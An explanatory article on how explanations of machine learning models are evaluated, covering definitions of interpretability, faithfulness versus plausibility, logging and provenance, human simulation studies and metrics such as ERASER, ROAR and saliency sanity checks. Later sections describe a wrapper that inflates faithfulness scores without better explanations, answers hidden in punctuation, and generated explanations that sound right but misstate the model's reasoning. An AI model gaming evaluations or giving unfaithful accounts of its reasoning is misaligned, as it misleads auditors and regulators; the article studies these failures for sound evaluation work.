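# How explanations of machine learning models are evaluated, and whether valid ones require detailed logging

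## What do interpretability, explanation and logging mean?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a machine learning model or its outputs. A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell why it produced a given output just by reading them. An explanation is a statement, in terms a person can use, of why a model or system produced an output or behaves as it does. Research on how to produce explanations is often called explainable AI. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years. Researchers have been slower to agree on what makes an explanation good, and on how much must be recorded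 about a model's training and use before anyone can explain it properly.

### What there is to explain about a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses software to turn a loan application into four numbers: the average age of the applicant's accounts, the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. A credit-scoring model then turns these numbers into a probability of repayment. The bank lends at 0.50 and above, so it refuses an applicant whose probability is 0.41. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) lists these four numbers among the inputs to the credit models of FICO, an American scoring company. FICO trained those models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

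The applicant will probably ask why the model predicted 0.41. A regulator who suspects discrimination cares more about how the model weighs factors such as late payments or young accounts across all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these local and global interpretability, and give a rejected loan as an example of the local kind. Someone else might ask about training, for instance why the model came to weigh young accounts so heavily and whether different data would have changed that. Others might ask how the bank used the model. The model produced only a probability, and the bank rejected the application because that probability fell below a cutoff of 0.50, which a person at the bank had chosen. A clerk may also have typed in the wrong debt ratio. An accurate explanation of the prediction would then cite a high debt ratio, and only the form's history would show that the figure was wrong.

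### Definitions of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself, or be presented, "in understandable terms to a human". They don't define "understandable", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They are more specific about when people need explanations. Nobody asks for one from a machine that sorts letters by postal code or from an aircraft collision avoidance system, because either mistakes have minor consequences or engineers have studied and validated the system enough to trust it. They argue that the need arises when people have specified the problem incompletely, so that the objective the model optimises omits something they care about. This differs from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason with, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. A bank that wants to lend fairly can't quantify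 what its model omits in this way, since its notion of fairness may be too abstract to write into the model in full, and high accuracy would not reveal the failure.

Lipton reaches much the same diagnosis and gives an example from Caruana and colleagues. A model of the risk of death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others. The pattern was presumably real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. A doctor who saw how the model used asthma might have spotted this problem, which could not be detected from the model's accuracy on past patients.

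His main charge is that the word itself is underspecified. Researchers gave diverse and sometimes discordant reasons for wanting interpretability, and many declared their models interpretable without further argument. It was not clear what their techniques had in common, and he concluded that claims of this sort had a "quasi-scientific character". He sorted the techniques under two headings. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he looks for it at three levels:

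- simulatability, where a person can take in the entire model and step through its calculation in reasonable time;
- decomposability, where each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning;
- algorithmic transparency, where people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, say, that it will converge to a unique solution.

Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied after training, and they need not reveal how the model works. They include written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar past cases.

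The bank's four-input regression does well on all three levels of transparency. A regression with thousands of heavily engineered inputs has only algorithmic transparency, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a sufficiently large linear model or a deep decision tree. Even readable weights can change with the choice of inputs. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

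Eight years later, interpretability still has no agreed definition. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the introduction to their technical specification on the subject, and use explainability as an umbrella term. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically. Training ordinarily looks for the parameters θ that minimise an error L(f(z; θ), y), where f is the model, z the input and y the right answer. Requiring an interpretable model adds the constraint that f must be "interpretable" to some target h, such as a loan officer, but nobody has a general formal condition to replace that word.

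Some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they draw the line in different places. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way that people understand. Explainability requires more, including the ability to answer relevant questions and be audited. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties explanation to mechanism and interpretation to meaning. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith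 and Thaler, 2026) nearly reverses Broniatowski's usage. It uses interpretability for a model's structure and inner workings, and explainability for how that structure maps onto scientists' existing knowledge of the domain.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds no consensus in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, some hold that explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably. Treating the two as synonyms therefore loses little, except where a particular author distinguishes them.

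### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose the bank now writes to the applicant that it declined the loan because the debt ratio was too high. This explanation is clear and sensible, but it may still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers often conflate the two.

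One of their examples applies easily to the bank. Engineers train a second model, a text generator, on explanations that people wrote. For the bank, these could be the letters that loan officers wrote before it automated its decisions. The generator then writes a letter for every refusal. These letters will read well because the ones it learned from did. But its training never compared its sentences with the scoring model's calculation, so it can produce a plausible but false letter about debt when young accounts caused the 0.41.

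Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and takes it for the model's reasoning. An obviously garbled explanation would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer. This fits the bank reasonably well, since it gets fewer complaints when its letters satisfy applicants. The US credit rule that Broniatowski quoted in 2021 instead requires faithfulness, since a creditor must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

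Not every definition of explanation requires it to identify what actually affected the decision. A draft ISO/IEC specification distinguished a rationale, which identifies causes that did affect a particular decision, from a justification, which gives enough information to choose that decision, whatever actually affected it. The draft counted either as an explanation if it was expressed in terms people can understand. So the letter about debt could qualify if a debt ratio like this applicant's is reason enough to refuse.

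For the question of logging, an explanation is valid if its claims about the model or the event are true. It does not have to be complete, so a short sentence about young accounts can be valid even though it leaves out nearly everything. Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can always explain a neural network completely by revealing every parameter and mathematical operation. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and, for a single image, 10 billion arithmetic operations. Such a record would be entirely accurate, but nobody would learn much from it. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat faithfulness and intelligibility as independent and ask for a sufficient amount of both.

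### Logs, traces, provenance and replay

A log is a record of events that software writes while a system runs or a model trains. The bank's scoring service might write one line per application, with the time, the four inputs, the model version, the score and the outcome.

A trace is the ordered log of one run of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search, and reading the results. Suppose the bank gives the whole application to an agent, which fetches the credit file, reads the payslips, calls the scoring model and writes the letter. The trace would record every model call, tool call and result. This extra detail, compared with the scoring service's single line, is useful because a mistake at any step can affect the later ones.

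Provenance is a record of where data, a model or an output came from and what people or programs did to it. For the debt ratio, it would trace the path from the lender's original figures, through the clerk's typing, to the model's input. For the model, it would identify the past loans in the training data. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, lists the provenance of training data as something that can help with transparency and accountability. The framework also distinguishes three properties. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what that means to the user. Under this division, a log contributes mostly to transparency. The log line for the refused applicant, for example, contains four inputs, a score of 0.41 and a refusal, but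 no reason for the refusal.

Replay means running a recorded process again, unchanged or with one step altered. With the saved inputs and the same version of the model, the bank can rerun the application to check that the recorded score of 0.41 is correct. It can then lower the debt ratio and run the model again to see whether the score passes 0.50, which begins to show which inputs mattered.

### Three ways in which an explanation might require a record

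Detailed logs might be necessary for an explanation to be true, for someone to produce it, or for someone else to check it. Whether a valid explanation requires them depends on which of these we mean.

It is hard to defend the claim that an explanation must be logged to be true. If young accounts pulled the score below 0.50, then a letter giving that reason is true whether or not the bank kept the log line. The only way to resist this is to define explainability so that it includes being auditable, as Gilpin and colleagues do. Under their definition, a system that leaves nothing to audit falls short even when every statement about it is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition has no such condition, so the disagreement over logging is partly about words.

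Producing an explanation, however, requires information about the model or the decision. The bank can describe the model's general behaviour from the stored model alone. To explain the applicant's 0.41, it also needs the four inputs and the version of the model that ran that day. If it has since retrained the model and kept neither, it can only guess at the reasons for the old decision or accurately describe a different model. Explaining why the model weighs young accounts as it does may also require the training data and perhaps a record of the training process. Some explanations therefore need records, but four numbers and a version label are much less than a detailed log, so how much must be recorded remains an open question.

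Even if the bank keeps every record and its letter is true, the applicant has only the bank's word for it. To check the letter, an outsider needs evidence and some reason to believe that the bank did not create that evidence afterwards. Zhong proposes that explanations carry evidence records, which keep the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim so that a reader can trace where it came from. He adds that describing an explanation in this way does not establish that it is faithful, or that anyone has understood it. For example, the text generator's letter about debt could come with a complete record of how it was written and still be unfaithful.

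## How do you test an explanation on people?

The most direct way to test whether people understand an explanation is to give it to them and see what they can do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a test application-grounded if domain experts do the job that the explanation is meant to help with, or a shorter version of it. As a baseline, they suggest measuring how well explanations written by humans help with the same task. For example, a bank could give its loan officers real applications with a model's scores and explanations, then count how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the results of such tests strong evidence, because they measure performance on the task the system is meant to help with. But experts' time is expensive, and these experiments are hard to design well.

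Human-grounded tests replace the real job with a simplified task that lay people can do, which makes participants cheaper and easier to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. Researchers choose a formal property, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and treat it as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This saves money and avoids the need for ethical approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are appropriate when a method is immature, when experiments on people would be unethical, or when earlier experiments on people have validated the proxy. It is easy to forget that last condition when claiming, for example, that a model with four inputs is more interpretable than one with forty, which relies on somebody having checked this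 with people.

### How a simulation test works

Doshi-Velez and Kim list three simplified tasks. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. This is quick, but it only measures which explanation people like. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who predicts that the model will refuse a good applicant is right if it does. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what change to the input would change it, such as how far the debt ratio must fall for the output to rise from 0.41 to 0.50.

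Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both simulation tasks. For the counterfactual task, they edited the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the counterfactual task the same way. Hase and Bansal objected to the original forward task because explanations often reveal the answer. For example, LIME approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and its explanation includes the predicted output, which a participant could copy.

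Their forward test therefore explains some inputs and asks about others. At the bank, it would work like this:

1. An officer studies 16 past applications and the model's decisions, without explanations.
2. She puts them away and predicts the model's decisions on 32 other applications.
3. She studies the same 16 again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the same 32 decisions again.

Suppose she gets 20 right the first time and 24 the second. The simulation score is her accuracy with explanations minus her accuracy without them:

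24/32 − 20/32 = 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points

Any such improvement may come partly from the officer's second look at the examples, so Hase and Bansal's attribution of it to the explanations alone seems slightly too strong. A group that repeated the test without explanations would show how much the second look helps.

The choice of applications matters too. If the model approved 90% of them, she could score 90% by predicting approval every time. If the model was nearly always right, she could score well by judging the applicants herself. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each class, so either strategy would score only 50%.

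The two tests also need different records. The bank could take the questions for a forward test from its logs, but for a counterfactual test it needs a working copy of the model, because the logs don't contain decisions on applications that nobody submitted.

### What simulation experiments have found

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study collected 2,166 responses across 39 tests. LIME improved participants' accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known case improved their accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. No other result was statistically significant.

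Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the twenty would look significant by luck even if the explanations had no effect. The margins of error were roughly plus or minus 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five points.

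One failure involved Anchor, a method that looks for a condition that nearly guarantees the prediction. Anchor explained a positive verdict on a review by the single word "bittersweet". An edited version of the review replaced that word with "teary", and the verdict turned negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the change.

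In earlier experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested models that people could read directly. They recruited 3,800 people online, including 1,250 for the first experiment, to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

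As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. It essentially disappeared in another, where some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual, so the extra numbers had probably distracted people. A loan officer who can predict that a model will give a score of 0.41 might likewise fail to notice that a clerk mistyped the debt ratio.

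Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared a decision tree with a list of weights as explanations of a neural network. Their 340 participants predicted how the network would sort wines or mushrooms into two unnamed types, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine, compared with 63.9% on both without it. Showing the weights made no significant difference.

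The weights may still have helped people when hidden, because each participant did some trials with the explanation and some without, and had already seen it before the trials without it. On wine, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% without seeing them, well above the 63.9% for people who had learned the tree. Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to remember. Their subtraction therefore measures what people lose when the explanation is hidden, whereas Hase and Bansal's measures what people gain when it first appears. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe only those who could follow the instructions.

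Participants did much worse when they had to flip the network's answer by changing one attribute of a wine. Those given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those given the tree.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their own answers fluently, which makes it more important to distinguish helpful explanations from convincing ones. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers the answers that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, gave to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to variants of those questions. The volunteers made each prediction first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of the answer they had seen. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

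The 2-point gain is small, and the study was too small to establish it firmly. The effect also varied with how the researchers made the variants, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. For instance, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

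Researchers increasingly save money by using AI models in place of human participants. Hong and Roth also tried this, and the results looked far better than with people. Explanations improved a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Those averages cover more models and questions than the human study, so the comparison is rough. But on the questions that humans also answered, the AI judge agreed with their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, so it would be unwise to treat the AI results as evidence about people.

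*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five AI judges, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations improved the weak judges' predictions but worsened those of the strong judges, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and these were often wrong. The same explanation can therefore get a positive or a negative score depending on how well its reader could already predict the output.

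### Testing explanations on the real job

Experiments on the real job are rarer, and small differences in design can change their conclusions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues tested whether explanations helped three professional analysts spot fraudulent online purchases, and reported a statistically significant increase in accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same analysts and found no evidence that explanations helped.

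The new study differed from the earlier one in three ways. In the earlier study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, whereas the true rate among those the analysts reviewed was about 15%. It also forced analysts to accept or reject each transaction, although in their actual job they could pass it to a senior colleague. Most importantly, it measured accuracy, which treats a mistake on a $20 order as equal to one on a $2,000 order. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a fraction of what perfect decisions would have earned. This measure accounts for the size of each order, the penalties for letting fraud through and the risk of losing an honest customer for good.

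Their experiment compared seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. Analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with one of five kinds of explanation, two of which were random or irrelevant. These fake explanations work like placebos in a drug trial. If they help as much as the real ones, the content of the real ones isn't what helps. The score-only condition is just as important, because it separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and explanations than by themselves. Nobody tested the doctors with the predictions alone, so the predictions could account for the entire improvement.

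The reversal shows that the earlier benefit may not hold under realistic conditions, but a study of three analysts at one merchant can't show that explanations are useless for detecting fraud, let alone in general. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which performance on forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task. This is a serious problem for human-grounded tests, which are useful mainly if their results apply to real tasks.

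### How rarely researchers test on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms suggesting human testing in their titles or abstracts. In 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, researchers had tested an explanation on people.

The true share is probably much higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out "user study", a very common term for such research. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites what is probably the same survey, but gives the figure as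 22% of 312 papers. For new methods at major conferences, a fifth seems a better estimate than 0.7%, though that still means most are not tested on people.

Many existing tests are poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

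### Whether people's judgments can be trusted

People may prefer explanations that are false. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that explanations could manipulate users into trusting biased models. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* summarises a meta-analysis of 97 user studies, which found that explanations increase people's belief that they understand a system. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such impressions reflect real understanding. Their participants rated a combination of several explanations among the best on the income data, but it improved their accuracy by only 0.33 points.

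A bad explanation is less likely to pass a simulation test, because the test compares people's predictions with what the model actually did. But *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for simulation tests, points out that an explanation can help someone predict a model even if its author knows nothing about the model's internals. If the bank's model is usually right, a sensible essay on who repays loans would help an officer predict its decisions, although the essay describes borrowers rather than the model. Balancing the model's right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, removes much of this advantage. *ALMANACS* instead tests predictions on inputs that differ systematically from the ones explained.

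Faithfulness to the model isn't enough either. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues displayed all eight weights of their larger model, the explanation could hardly have been more faithful, because it was the model itself. Yet participants predicted that model's outputs less accurately than those of any other model, including the black boxes. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately. They recommend combining tests on people with tests against the model.

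## How do you measure whether an explanation matches the model?

To test an explanation against the model, a program usually alters the input or the model in some way and calculates a score from what happens. Researchers have invented a great many of these scores. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, collected 362 publications that proposed one and grouped the results into 41 families. They classify each family along three dimensions:

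- the quality it measures, which may be brevity, agreement with human expectations, coverage of every case, faithfulness, similar explanations for similar inputs, stable results on repeated runs, or speed;
- the type of explanation it applies to, such as scores for input features, higher-level concepts, examples, simple models that imitate the complicated one, or written text;
- how far the tester has to interfere, from reading the explanation alone, through observing the model, altering the input and altering the model, to building a special case with a known answer.

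Metrics most often measure faithfulness, which the survey calls fidelity. Eighteen families of metrics measure it directly and three more do so in part. According to the survey, 25 families suit feature attributions, but researchers had applied only two to written explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted.

The third dimension affects what data a tester must have kept. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, only tests that leave the model intact show how good an explanation is in the setting where people use it. Tests that retrain or scramble the model, or that need a known answer, evaluate an explanation method in general. The bank could test an explanation on the intact model with the records it needs to explain the refusal, but to retrain the model it would also need the training data.

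A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, it might give −0.12 to the young accounts and −0.03 to the debt ratio. If the input is an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. Researchers invented most of the tests below for attributions of this kind.

### Removing what the explanation cites

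If an explanation names the inputs that drove a prediction, then the prediction should change when those inputs disappear. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores based on this idea. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer y for the input x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without the cited features)

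sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|cited features only)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the explanation cites the words "superb" and "moving". The probability falls to 0.3 when those two words are removed, and to 0.8 when only those two words are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the prediction depended on the cited words, and low sufficiency, meaning those words were nearly enough by themselves. Some authors reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both, which would make it −0.1 here.

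Neither score means much on its own. An explanation that cited the entire review would have a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so a fair comparison has to fix how many words each method may cite. Dembinsky and colleagues also note that few metrics have a threshold for a good score. They suggest comparing the score with that of a random explanation, which at least shows whether the method beats guessing.

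Redundancy can also produce a misleading score. If the review called the film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting "superb" might barely change the probability, because "wonderful" carries the same information. Comprehensiveness would be low even if the model had used "superb" as the explanation claimed.

DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and did not claim to have found the best metrics. They also scored explanations by their overlap with words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They point out that this overlap measures plausibility and can't establish that the model relied on those words.

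### Inputs unlike the training data

The main technical objection to removal tests is that they run the model on kinds of input it was never trained on. Nobody would write a review that said only "superb moving", for example. The bank's model needs four numbers, so the tester can't leave a feature blank and might replace the number of late payments with the average. If the average is three and the applicant's accounts are a month old, she has created a customer who could hardly exist. The score may then change because the input is strange, whether or not late payments mattered.

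In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged images were unfamiliar.

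Their solution was to retrain after every removal. The test, known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in every image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the saliency method.

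Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed, as it should.

They then applied ROAR to three large image collections, training five networks for each condition. The methods tested included gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly; integrated gradients, which add up such measurements along a path from a black image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network. None of the three did better than choosing pixels at random, at any level of removal. They also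 did not beat a Sobel filter, a standard tool that finds edges in an image without using a model.

Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Plain SmoothGrad, which only averages the maps, did no better than random. In 2018 this looked like a clear ranking, and Hooker and colleagues called the two methods' success important progress, although they couldn't explain it.

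### What the retraining test rewards

Part of the explanation may be that ROAR favours blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), one of the paper's own saliency methods scored slightly below two rivals with smoother maps, but caught up once its maps were smoothed too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested the idea more systematically by blurring saliency maps with a standard filter that had no access to the model or the image. Such a filter can't add information about the model, but the blurred maps got a better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second filter, which spreads each high score to neighbouring pixels, improved the ROAR score in 74 of the 81.

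Blurring changes which pixels are removed. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, whereas a solid block can hide a bird's entire head. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels at random and retrained the network, which was still 71% accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area instead, accuracy fell to 28%. Neither choice depended on the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' advantage could come from the shape of what they removed.

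The 81 comparisons count only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. They also share datasets and networks, so they are not 81 independent confirmations. But Song and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on them. In their example, each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of the first pixel. Some models rely on the first pixel and some on the second, and a faithful saliency map gives the higher score to whichever pixel the model uses. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the new maps contain no information about the model. They still get the best possible ROAR score, because removing the first pixel removes all information about the label.

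The example shows that ROAR measures which pixels are informative about the right answer, but a model may use different ones. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one under investigation, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. That is plausible for a network that has learned its task well, but less plausible for one with a hidden flaw, where an explanation would be most useful.

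ROAD, a revised test designed to prevent the shape of the removed area from leaking information, had the same bias. The blurred maps did better in 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how blurry each method's maps are alongside its score, and they don't recommend abandoning either test. Their evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the bias may differ in text or in a table of loan applications.

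### Raising the score without a better explanation

A second objection is that someone can raise these scores without improving the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

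Their method exploits the fact that the test inputs look unlike ordinary texts. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, cited words alone, and texts with the cited words missing, then wrapped it around the original model. If the detector classifies an input as a complete text, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise, the wrapper assigns the original answer a probability of 1 if the input contains only the cited words and 0 if those words are missing. In the earlier example, the probability would stay at 0.9 for the complete text, fall from 0.3 to 0 without the cited words, and rise from 0.8 to 1 with only the cited words. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and sufficiency would improve from 0.1 to −0.1, but a user with a real review would notice no difference.

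Here is how the wrapper changed comprehensiveness on film reviews, where each explanation cited the top 10% of words. Attention explanations use the weights a language network gives to words when combining them.

| Explanation | Original model | With the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

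Random words with the wrapper scored well above every genuine method without it. The model's accuracy on the reviews stayed the same. Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average, mainly because the original model was already 85.8% confident when given only the cited words, which left little room for improvement.

Because the wrapper changes the model, it can't be used to rig a comparison of several explanation methods on one model that nobody may alter. But a bank that supplies both the model and the explanations could use it, and a regulator who saw only the scores would not find out. Comparisons between models can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Two models that give identical outputs on real reviews may, for incidental reasons, give different outputs on fragments, and the one whose output changes more will seem to have more faithful explanations.

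Hsia and colleagues discuss an alternative to retraining. Hase and colleagues suggested adding texts with random words removed to the training data, so that fragments would no longer be unfamiliar to the model. This has to happen before the model goes into use, so it doesn't help anyone test an existing model. Hsia and colleagues also object that making the inputs familiar doesn't by itself show that the scores measure anything useful.

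The other repair, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on texts with random words missing, then tests whether that model can recover the right label from the words cited in the explanation. It is meant to catch systems that encode the answer in the explanation. For example, a system that picks out words from a review and then classifies the review from those words could pick a full stop when it predicts "positive" and a comma otherwise. The punctuation would reveal the predicted label without giving any evidence for it. EVAL-X should give such explanations a low score, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the answer that got the best possible score.

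### Scrambling the model

Other tests change the model instead of removing parts of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. This took 17 steps in their largest network. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. Randomizing the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change a great deal. The bank's letter generator would fail a test like this if it used only the application, because its letters would still give the debt ratio as the reason no matter how much someone scrambled the scoring model.

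In a second test, the researchers changed the training data. They shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled a seven, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing the relationship between images and correct labels.

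Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores broad regions of an image using one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after many layers had been scrambled, but the signs of the scores changed, so pixels that had counted for the prediction could now count against it. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell almost to zero when pixels were ranked by signed scores, but stayed high when they were ranked by absolute values.

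The surviving outline comes from the image itself. Integrated gradients multiplies a measure of the model's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value minus its value in a reference image, so a bright digit on a black background will show up even when the sensitivities are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. A person who sees a bird's outline in a heat map may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the map would look much the same for a network that recognised nothing.

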